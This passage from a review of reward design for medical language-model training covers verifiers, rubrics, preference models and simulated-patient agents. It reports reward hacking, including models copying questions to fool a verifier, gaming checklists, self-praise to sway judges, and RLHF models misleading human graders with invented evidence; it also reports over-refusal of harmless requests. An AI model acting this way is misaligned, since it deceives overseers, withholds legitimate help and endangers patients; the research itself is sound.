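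The main weakness of the experiment is that Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same detectors that supplied the penalties. If a model learned to announce its answer early in words unlike the stock phrases, as the Med-RLVR model had, the detectors would miss it. When Tarek and Beheshti varied the thresholds, misplaced text fell from 13 to 2 per cent with the penalties, but early answers made up at most 1 per cent of responses even without them. Either early answers were rare in these models or the detector missed them. The 15 participants in the human evaluation usually preferred the penalised Llama to the untrained one, but this doesn't settle the question because the comparison mixes the effect of the penalties with the effect of fine-tuning.

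A language model used as a verifier can fail more completely. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model using only HuatuoGPT-o1's 3-billion-parameter verifier, the model learned to repeat the question as its answer. When asked which test detects the rabies virus in a corneal smear, it copied the question and received a score of 0.96 out of 1. An exact-match program would have given it zero. In theory, this kind of false positive does the most damage, because the trained model can produce it for any question.

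The choice of scorer also changed the length of answers to open questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used about 70 tokens per answer. Training with a Jaccard score cut this to fewer than 7, while training with a different model as the scorer raised it to 368. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked 54.4 per cent of the short answers and 60.1 per cent of the long ones correct, compared with 49.4 per cent before training. Qiu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours longer answers. The longer answers may also have contained more correct information, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

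### Checking the steps

A format penalty does not check the content of the reasoning, so researchers have also tried a decomposed reward, which scores the soundness of intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The clearest comparison is in mathematics and engineering. *PRIME* (2026) describes training runs that differ only in whether a model-based verifier, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, considered the reasoning as well as the final answer. Checking both raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent, and that of a 14-billion-parameter one from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent. The paper's explanation is that scoring only the answer rewards lucky guesses. Medical multiple-choice questions should be at least as vulnerable, since a blind guess among five options is right 20 per cent of the time.

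Rewards in medical versions of this training check less than their names suggest. *Clinical-R1* (2025) introduces Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), a method related to GRPO that adds together rewards for accuracy, clinical reasoning and consistency. A response earns the clinical reasoning reward only if it contains one marked section that works through possible diagnoses and another that draws a conclusion. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model reportedly reasoned more truthfully and completely than one trained with ordinary GRPO, with similar gains in accuracy. However, the Med-RLVR model showed that a policy can easily fill required sections with the wrong material, and the clinical reasoning reward has the same weakness. Any improvement in truthfulness must come from the other two rewards or from the model considering several diagnoses before choosing one.

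A reward can also check the content of a long text one claim at a time. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) applies this to the notes doctors write after consultations. The reward for GRPO is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a note's claims that are correct) and recall (the share of the required claims that the note includes). Suppose a note should include ten facts. A note that makes eight claims, six of them correct, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 score of 0.67. Adding four invented claims would lower the F1 score to 0.55 but leave recall unchanged.

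*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows why this protection against padding matters. In its experiments on permit-and-forbid rules, where a program could work out exactly which reasons justified a decision, rewards based only on recall encouraged the model to list extra reasons. The experiments also compared verifiers that tended to accept bad reasons with ones that tended to reject good reasons. The model exploited the lenient verifiers, while the strict ones only weakened the learning signal. The paper recommends measuring a verifier's errors before training and, if some error is unavoidable, preferring strictness. This agrees with the theory of verifier errors, but the evidence comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model and an artificial task. The task also doesn't capture a drawback of strictness in medicine, where a verifier that rejects unusual but sound reasoning teaches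 the model to avoid it.

### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after training may not mean that the model learned from the rewards. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, on rewards assigned at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

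Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they should push the model in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.85 can rise to 1. Updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. One of Qwen's tendencies is to solve problems in the style of computer code, which works well. Other researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

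Memorisation is another possible explanation. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each test problem, it reproduced the remaining text of 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen had probably seen the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the hypothesis that training on meaningless rewards leads the model to recall memorised answers instead of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a fresh set of problems.

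Some of the improvement may not concern mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, including whether it asks for the final answer in a box. If a model starts with an unsuitable prompt, its first score is too low and almost any training may appear to help. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random rewards as a way to measure what a model can already do with a little further training. Their effect depended on the state of the starting model and on the input. Training on strings of random tokens gave very different results with and without a mathematics instruction.

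These findings matter for medicine because the Med-RLVR, Med-U1, MedCalc-Env and mixed-reward experiments all used Qwen models. AlphaMed used Llama, so its gains are less open to this objection, but much of its improvement did not depend on good questions. The starting model averaged 50.8 per cent over the six tests. Training on 1,200 MedQA questions added 8.2 points, while training on the same number of machine-made PubMedQA questions added 4.9, or 60 per cent as much. PubMedQA's labels are noisy but far from random, so some of the 4.9 points may reflect real learning. But Liu and colleagues also found that training only on questions the model had already answered correctly five times out of five was enough to beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. They took this as a warning about the benchmarks. It also suggests that the training partly taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

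Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model on calculations, changing only the answer key, and the copy trained on the corrected key did better, so correct labels clearly add something. The natural next test would be to train a third copy on random answers, in the same format and for the same number of steps. Comparing that copy with the starting model would measure how much of the gain comes from learning the format and drawing on existing knowledge. Comparing it with the copy trained on correct labels would measure how much comes from the key's medical content.

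### From exam questions to consultations

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of a doctor's work. One MedQA question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has burning on urination, and asks for the best treatment. The correct answer is option E, the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. A good reply to a real patient would also give the dose and duration, ask about allergies, and tell her to seek help if she develops a fever or back pain. None of this affects the reward. The question also supplies the relevant findings, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to decide what to ask.

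Exam questions may not require much reasoning. The Med-RLVR model's reasoning stayed much shorter than is usual in mathematics, and the team saw no sign that the model checked its own work. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Med-U1, accuracy on most tasks peaked at around 512 tokens of reasoning, and more reasoning reduced accuracy on one of the easier tests. The researchers think such questions depend more on quick recognition than on step-by-step reasoning.

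Qiu and colleagues tested transfer directly, by scoring their models on 100 HealthBench conversations with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

| Starting model | Exam average: before, letters only, mixed | HealthBench sample: before, letters only, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.7%, 57.2%, 59.8% | 0.67, 0.62, 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2%, 69.8%, 72.4% | 0.73, 0.74, 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8%, 71.6%, 71.8% | 0.87, 0.87, 0.83 |

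After mixed training, exam scores rose and HealthBench scores fell for all three models. Training on letters alone barely changed the two stronger models' HealthBench scores but lowered the weakest model's, even though its exam score rose by 12.5 points. The most likely reason for the decline after mixed training is that Jaccard similarity gives higher scores to very short answers, which leave out advice that earns points on HealthBench. Qiu and colleagues also point out that their training data contained no conversations.

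The sample is small, and a score of 0.87 for a 4-billion-parameter model suggests a lenient judge. Still, the results do not support the assumption that better exam scores mean better consultations. Training helped somewhat on questions closer to the training task. On 1,000 open questions with short reference answers, training on letters alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.4 to 54.0 per cent, almost as much as mixed training did.

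*CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) moved further from multiple choice. It trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters on open questions in 13 languages, each with one correct answer but no list of options. GPT-4o wrote the 15,774 questions from a US government health website, and native speakers and people with medical training checked them. The reward combined GPT-4.1's rating of correctness, from 0 to 1, with checks on format and on whether the response was in the language of the question.

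The largest model answered 70.0 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.7 per cent for the original Qwen model of that size. It also kept to the right language 95.0 per cent of the time, up from 41.5. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 29.6 to 54.4 per cent correct. These models are larger than most of those above, and the experiment extends the earlier ones but does not replicate them. A language model judged correctness. The team fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 worked answers before reinforcement learning on about 2,500 questions, so a comparison with the original model does not isolate the effect of the reward. A correct diagnosis in Yoruba or Amharic is useful to people whom most medical models serve badly, but the reward covers only one correct conclusion per question, not the rest of the advice a patient would need.

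## Training experiments that set separate criteria against overall judgements

Most replies to patients can't be checked against a single correct letter or number, so a developer must either score them on several criteria or rely on an overall judgement. A fair test of the two methods would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same computing power, and change only the scorer. Clinicians would then grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions. The closest change little besides the scorer but use language models as the final graders. OpenAI's experiment used human graders but tested responses to unsafe requests, not medical answers.

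### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In 2024, OpenAI wanted a chatbot that refused dangerous requests in a set style and still answered harmless ones. Ratings from people gave uneven results. Some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes the team's alternative:

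1. The researchers split their policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
2. For each type of request, they wrote down which combinations of propositions make an answer ideal, flawed or unacceptable.
3. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers tuned its prompts on 518 answers that they had labelled by hand.
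4. A linear formula combines the probabilities into a safety score.
5. During training, this score is added to the score of a reward model that had learned from human ratings of helpfulness alone.

The total reward is therefore

total = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is one of the grader's probabilities and each w is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the type of request. To set the weights, the team generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. For every pair in which answer A should beat answer B, they minimised

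loss = max(0, 1 + total of B − total of A)

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to an answer with forbidden content and 1.5 to a good refusal. The loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. Weights of +1 for refusing and −1.5 for forbidden content would raise the refusal to 2.5 and lower the other answer to 0.5, which brings the loss to zero. Now suppose a refusal that scolds the user has a helpfulness score of 1.6, and scolding has a weight of −0.8. Its total is 1.6 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.8. The good refusal leads by only 0.7, so a loss of 0.3 remains and the fitting increases the penalty for scolding. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and developers can change a rule without collecting new ratings.

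The team trained three versions of a large model. Researchers from the team then graded the answers without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

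The model trained on human safety ratings was the safest, but it refused about 15 per cent of harmless requests. The rules gave the best balance by F1 score, which weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. In medicine the two errors often don't matter equally, since a needless refusal usually harms a patient less than dangerous advice does.

Only 70 of the graded prompts called for a firm refusal, so the first and third rows differ in safety by only a few answers. A larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from public conversations gives clearer evidence. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as safe 85.7 per cent of answers from the first version, 98.8 per cent from the second and 95.2 per cent from the third.

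The team also had to fix the human ratings data before the comparison. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the team's test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data included a refusal that raters had marked down, so the reward model had not learned that such refusals were bad. The team added more of these examples by hand and trained again. This shows a weakness of preference data, because nobody noticed the gap until training had finished. But a better mix of examples might have narrowed the difference further. The graders also knew the written policy well, which may have favoured the model trained on it.

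The results depended on a strong grader. The largest grader judged 93.6 per cent of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8 per cent, and models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. The best method combined rules and preferences, since dropping the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts also increased refusals slightly.

### Rubrics against overall ratings on HealthBench

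In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI applied separate criteria to medical questions. They had GPT-4o write a rubric for each of 20,166 questions, using a reference answer as a guide. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).

They tested two kinds of aggregation. In *explicit* aggregation, an LLM judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. One question from the dataset shows how this can go wrong. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.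 The table scores two invented answers against that question's rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Gives all 780 mEq, with full working | Gives 150 mEq, with a brief reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
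| Interprets the blood result behind the formula | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The answer with five times the recommended dose scores slightly higher than the safe one. To reverse this, a physician would have to give the dose more weight than the working, or give zero for that dosing error alone. Giving zero to any answer that misses an essential criterion would not help, because the safe answer misses one too.

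In *implicit* aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This takes one call to the judge per answer instead of one per criterion. The method did best overall, and Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed sums can be brittle. But because the judge is making an overall judgement guided by a checklist, the method's success is only indirect evidence for adding up separate verdicts.

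On the full HealthBench, the best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training on scores a judge gave without a rubric. In a smaller experiment that better separates the causes, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the final grader.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
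|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's mark, with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's mark, with a physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge's mark, with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the judge's unaided score by 12.0 points. Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric gained 7.8 points, so much of the benefit came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. The rubric written without a reference answer beat the reference-based score by only 0.3 points, although the paper describes this as a significant improvement.

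Model-written rubrics did about as well as those written by physicians. The 1.1-point difference between them is probably noise, since apparently the same training method scored 37.2 per cent in another of the team's experiments. In that experiment, weighting all criteria equally gave 38.8 per cent, and using only the essential ones gave 34.9 per cent. Including a broad range of criteria seems to have mattered more than how they were weighted, at least on this test.

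Rubrics also helped weak judges. On the team's own medical questions, a model trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 22.0 per cent without rubrics and 26.7 per cent with them. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, rubrics made almost no difference, and the scores were 24.9 and 25.0 per cent.

No clinician graded the trained models' answers. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so the test favours models that learned to cover many points. The models also did better on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7 per cent in relative terms, which suggests that they learned more than how to satisfy a checklist. The experiment compared rubrics only with a language model's general impression. It did not include a reward model trained on preferences, so it does not show how rubrics compare with RLHF.

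### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, did compare checklists with reward models, using 130,000 everyday instructions that people had given to chatbots. Their method works as follows:

1. Several smaller models answer each instruction, some well and some badly.
2. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model looks at these answers, lists the ways an answer could fail and turns the list into weighted yes-or-no requirements.
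3. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two new answers.
4. The larger model marks each answer on every requirement from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the marks are averaged. Where a program can check the requirement, such as whether a word appears, its verdict counts too.
5. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

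For comparison, the team used two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the preferred answers. They also had the larger Qwen model mark each answer as a whole, 25 times, without a checklist. All the versions used the same source of instructions and the same training method. The team kept only the 40 per cent of pairs with the largest gap between answers, and the one remaining difference was how they measured that gap. For checklists they used the gap on any single requirement, and for reward models the gap in the overall score.

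| Scorer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether an answer meets the stated requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a language model to compare whole answers, and adjust the scores for style or length. Training with checklists gave the best results on the first two tests, though its lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench was small, and training with Skywork gave the best results on the other two. Each kind of scorer therefore did best on the tests that resembled it, and the claim in the paper's title holds only for following instructions.

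The last row gives the cleanest comparison of separate criteria with an overall judgement, because the same model marked both. The checklist led by 3.7 to 8.0 points on all four tests. An instruction to translate a sentence into Spanish suggests why. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

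However, the checklist needed far more computing power. Marking the answers took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors, while training took about 3 hours. Reducing the number of marks per requirement from 25 to five cut the marking time to 40 hours but made the gains on harder instructions less consistent.

Two findings should worry a medical developer. First, in early runs the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, apparently because this satisfied the checklist. The team had to add a general requirement to address the request directly. Second, the checklist scores were poor at identifying safe answers. On a public test of how well scorers predict preferences, they favoured the better answer in 71.4 per cent of the safety cases, against 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM. A checklist drawn from a request tends to cover what the user asked for,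 so if a patient asks how much ibuprofen to take without mentioning her anticoagulant, the checklist may omit it too.

The method also uses the checklist only to choose between answers before training starts. The policy cannot adapt to the checklist over thousands of updates, as it can in GRPO, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-term reward hacking.

### Rules drawn from comparisons

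Developers can also use preferences to find the rules. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, gave 256 pairs of answers to DeepSeek-R1 and had it reason about why one answer in each pair was better. The model then extracted general rules from that reasoning, such as avoiding unsupported claims, and merged duplicates. During training, a smaller Llama model checked each answer against every rule. The training reward was the rescaled share of rules met plus an ordinary reward model's score.

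Wang and Xiong used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with and without the rules, keeping the starting model and reward model the same. In length-adjusted comparisons with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the version with rules won 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.8 per cent for the best version without them.

Most of this gain seems to have come from an extra instruction telling the judge to accept an answer only if it was concise as well as meeting the rule. Without the request for conciseness, the win rate was 14.5 or 16.5 per cent, depending on how the researchers scaled the reward, which is no better than the best version without rules. The extracted rules may still have had some value. During a second pass through the training data, the win rate on the training task fell for the ordinary version but not for the rule-based one. However, a version with settings chosen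 to control length also held steady, and each of these tests used only 128 prompts. Language models did all the grading.

The judge was not very consistent either. When Wang and Xiong let its answers vary at random and asked it the same question 100 times, it gave its most common verdict about 83 per cent of the time. They turned off this variation in training, which makes the verdict in borderline cases consistent but not necessarily correct.

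Rules extracted once, before training, cannot cover faults that appear later. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for new criteria at every step. The current policy and an earlier version answer the same prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of these answers and turns any important difference that the rubric misses into a new weighted criterion. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric, and the judge scores the answers against the longer list.

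In the paper's chemistry example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both this padded answer and a focused one get full marks until a comparison reveals the difference.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from missing criteria. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. The error in each training update is then at most

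total weight of the missing criteria × a factor that depends on the policy

If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10 and the new ones recover 6 of it, the limit on the error falls by 60 per cent, though the actual error may fall by more or less. The proof also assumes that every criterion in the rubric is true and has the right weight, which may not hold when a language model writes the criteria.

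This method improved results by up to 8 per cent over fixed human-written rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests and on expert questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, but not medicine. The test rubrics did not include the new criteria, so the gains did not come simply from training on the test criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the tests, while GPT-4.1-mini judged answers during training. However, the new method had help from o3-mini that the fixed rubrics did not.

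### Preference training on clinical tasks

Preference training has worked well on some medical tasks. Savage and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on five clinical tasks, using small Llama and Mistral models. Fine-tuning alone was enough for sorting text into categories, where an example of the right label tells the model nearly everything it needs. DPO gave further improvement on three harder tasks:

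- clinical reasoning
- summarising medical text
- triage, which means deciding how urgent a message is and who should handle it.

One likely reason is that DPO also shows the model a worse answer. A summary can be wrong in many ways, such as leaving out an allergy, and a good example alone does not show which omissions matter. DPO therefore had more information to learn from. The study supports using preferences after fine-tuning but does not compare them with a rubric or a program-checked reward.

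In *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, Dou and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for how a doctor should conduct a consultation and used them to generate preference data. They then trained a model to prefer conversations that followed the diagnostic process. In tests with standardised patients, this training raised the model's diagnostic accuracy by 17.6 per cent and did better than conventional RLHF. The result suggests that raters' or models' choices are more useful when they follow an explicit account of what a good consultation involves. It does not show that preferences work better than rules, because the preferences came from rules.

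Ranked Preference Reinforcement Optimization, a method from 2025, ranks a group of reasoning chains for each question rather than just a pair. It learns from these rankings using the Bradley–Terry model with a KL penalty. Templates guide the reasoning through the usual clinical steps, and the method tries to correct weak chains. On medical exam questions and data from a Taiwanese hospital, a model with 2 billion parameters outperformed several models with 7 to 20 billion. The larger models had different training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking. The templates, which are a kind of rule, may also explain part of the gain.

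These results agree with those of UltraMedical, which was trained on preference pairs and came within half a point of AlphaMed on MedQA. A model can learn medical skills from preferences when the people or models that supply them know the subject, but this training is riskier when the grader cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

### Learning to convince the grader

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this risk in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. RLHF made the answers more convincing but did not make the model better at either task. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

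Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they learned to support wrong answers to the reading questions with selected or invented evidence and arguments that sounded consistent. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read or passed the simple tests people tried. An existing method for detecting deliberate deception from a model's internal activity did not reliably detect this behaviour.

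The participants were not clinicians and the tasks were not medical, but a busy doctor may also have only a few minutes to check an answer. Each accepted error is a false positive, and training on raters' later choices would reward the model for making the error look right.

Separate criteria do not remove this problem if a language model applies them. Rezaei and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which models trained on rubrics began to praise their own answers. A model might call its advice "the most relevant", for example, and the judge might then mark a criterion about relevance as met. A criterion that names a drug and a dose is harder to satisfy with praise because it leaves the judge little room for interpretation. The protection therefore depends more on how specific the criteria are than on having a list of them.

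### Rules and preferences in one medical model

The Baichuan medical models combine the two approaches by stage and by type of question. *Baichuan-M1*, which uses rules for checkable questions and a reward model for the others, describes three stages of training:

1. The model learns to produce reasoning that makes the known correct answer more likely. This stage needs no reward model.
2. A version of DPO that works token by token teaches it from preferred and rejected answers.
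3. PPO trains it further against a reward model.

The team included expert knowledge from different fields in the preference data, hoping to reduce reward hacking. In this order, the model does not encounter a learned score until it can already reason. DeepSeek-R1's developers similarly used preference rewards only near the end of training.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) trains its model in three stages, first on rule-based rewards to develop its reasoning, then on rubrics to improve its medical answers, and finally on conversations with several turns. Its developers removed the KL penalty, partly because it held back growth in the reward. Removing it saves computing power but takes away a safeguard against reward hacking, so an independent measure of quality matters more during training. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the next model in the series, focuses on how a model questions patients before it reaches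 a decision.

Such staged training is practical because a program can check a diagnosis while a rubric covers the advice that goes with it. But each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so developers cannot tell from a good final score which reward was responsible. To find out, they would have to train one copy that skips the rubric stage and another that replaces it with a preference reward model, then have clinicians judge the answers from all three models without knowing which model wrote them.

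## Simulated patients: agents rewarded only for the final decision

In most of the experiments so far, the model received all its facts in the prompt and never had to decide what to ask or when to stop. A program can check the decision at the end of a consultation, but that check doesn't assess the questions that led to it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied what a model learns when it is rewarded only for the final decision. They used simulated patients so that they could calculate the best possible questioning exactly.

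### Three tasks with a known best policy

The agent has one of three tasks:

- *Refills*: approve, change, refuse or escalate a repeat prescription for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. It can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function.
- *Acute diagnosis*: choose among five actions, up to emergency treatment, for a patient with chest or abdominal pain. It can ask about 18 findings.
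- *Dosing*: choose no anticoagulant, a reduced dose or a full dose, using up to six findings about the risks of clots and bleeding.

Each patient has a hidden state, such as high severity, that determines which action is best. At each turn, the agent either asks about one finding or commits to an action, which ends the case. A program then computes the reward:

R = U − 0.03 × number of questions

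U is the utility of that action for a patient in that state, taken from a table that Murphy and Saenz wrote. An action with a utility of 0.90 after three questions receives a reward of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. A fourth question is worth asking only if it raises the expected utility by more than 0.03.

Because every probability in the simulation is known, the researchers could work out the best policy. This policy considers how each possible answer would change the best action, and stops when no question is expected to add more reward than is deducted for asking it. In the diagnosis task, it asks about 3.9 questions and earns 0.161 more reward per patient than the best fixed action. Perfect optimization would therefore produce careful questioning here, whereas in the omitted-attributes theorem it leads to a bad result. The reward scores the decision correctly but gives no information about which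 questions helped.

### Higher scores from fewer questions

Murphy and Saenz used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 300 simulated cases per task, with eight attempts at each. They usually tested it on 60 new cases. In the diagnosis task, training on the final reward alone raised the average value from 0.251 to 0.285 over three runs. But the value for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, and the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8.

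Asking 0.7 fewer questions accounts for about 0.02 of the gain, so roughly three fifths of it came from asking less rather than deciding better. The harm to high-risk patients barely shows in the average because only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. A fall of 0.062 in their value lowers the average by 0.002.

For one of those two patients, who had abdominal pain, the best policy asked four questions, chose emergency treatment and scored 0.83. In half of its 12 attempts, the trained model asked one question, admitted the patient to hospital and scored 0.17. Murphy and Saenz call this *premature commitment*. Adding back the penalty for questions gives utilities of 0.95 for emergency treatment and 0.20 for admission. An agent that chose emergency treatment without asking anything would have scored 0.95, more than the best policy. Guessing this way scores worse only over many patients,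 because it also sends people with mild illness for emergency treatment. GRPO compares attempts at the same case, so a lucky guess gets a larger advantage than careful questioning that leads to the same decision.

Two patients are too few to show how often this happens. Murphy and Saenz also report *support*, the share of cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. For high-risk patients, support fell from 0.50 to an average of 0.33, because one of the three runs lost the only patient that the untrained model could handle. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.038, but its tables give 0.33, which is also what the three runs average to.)

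Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found related behaviour in MediQ, a test in which a language model plays the patient. Training on the final answer raised the reward, but the agent's questions did not uncover more new facts. When the researchers replaced every patient reply with "unknown", accuracy fell by 10.75 points before training but only 5.5 points after it, which shows that the trained agent relied less on the replies. They argue that each weakness hides the other, because an agent that uses answers poorly gains little from good questions, and an agent that asks poor questions gets little practice in using answers.

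However, a reward for the final decision does not always shorten consultations. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on correct diagnoses alone, with no penalty for asking questions. The model went from asking 1.46 questions per consultation to 2.25, and its average accuracy on four tests rose from 49.5 to 58.7 per cent. A penalty may explain why Murphy and Saenz's agent asked fewer questions, but the two studies also used different models and cases, and nobody has yet tested the effect of changing only the penalty.

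### Credit for informative questions

A stepwise program check compares each step with a reference, which is difficult here because different questions can lead to an equally sound decision. Murphy and Saenz instead gave the agent credit when an answer reduced uncertainty about the hidden state. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible state. The credit for one question and the reward used in training are

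credit = H before the answer − H after the answer

training reward = U − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total credit

where λ sets the weight of the credit. They tested every model on the original reward, without the credit, so a model could not do better in the test just by collecting it.

They also tried training the two skills separately. In one phase, the agent could only ask questions and earned rewards for making the hidden state easier to identify. In the other, it chose an action based on the findings it had gathered.

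| Training for the diagnosis task | Average value | High-risk value | Moderate-risk support | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Final reward only (three runs) | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| With credit, λ = 0.2 (three runs) | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases (one run) | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.74 | 5.0 |

The best evidence that the credit helped is the rise in support among the 35 moderate-risk patients, from 0.38 to 0.67. The gain in average value is small, and the ranges of the runs overlap. The credit did not restore careful questioning, since the agent still asked far fewer than 3.9 questions, and only 1.1 to 1.5 in high-risk cases.

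The last row shows how much the ranking depends on the invented penalty of 0.03 per question. Without the penalty, the decisions are worth about 0.45 after separate training and 0.38 after training with credit. If the penalty were below about 0.027, the agent from separate training would have the higher average value. Midway through the separate training run, the agent had handled both high-risk patients in at least one attempt, with a value of 0.248. But Murphy and Saenz chose this checkpoint based on its test results, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of training.

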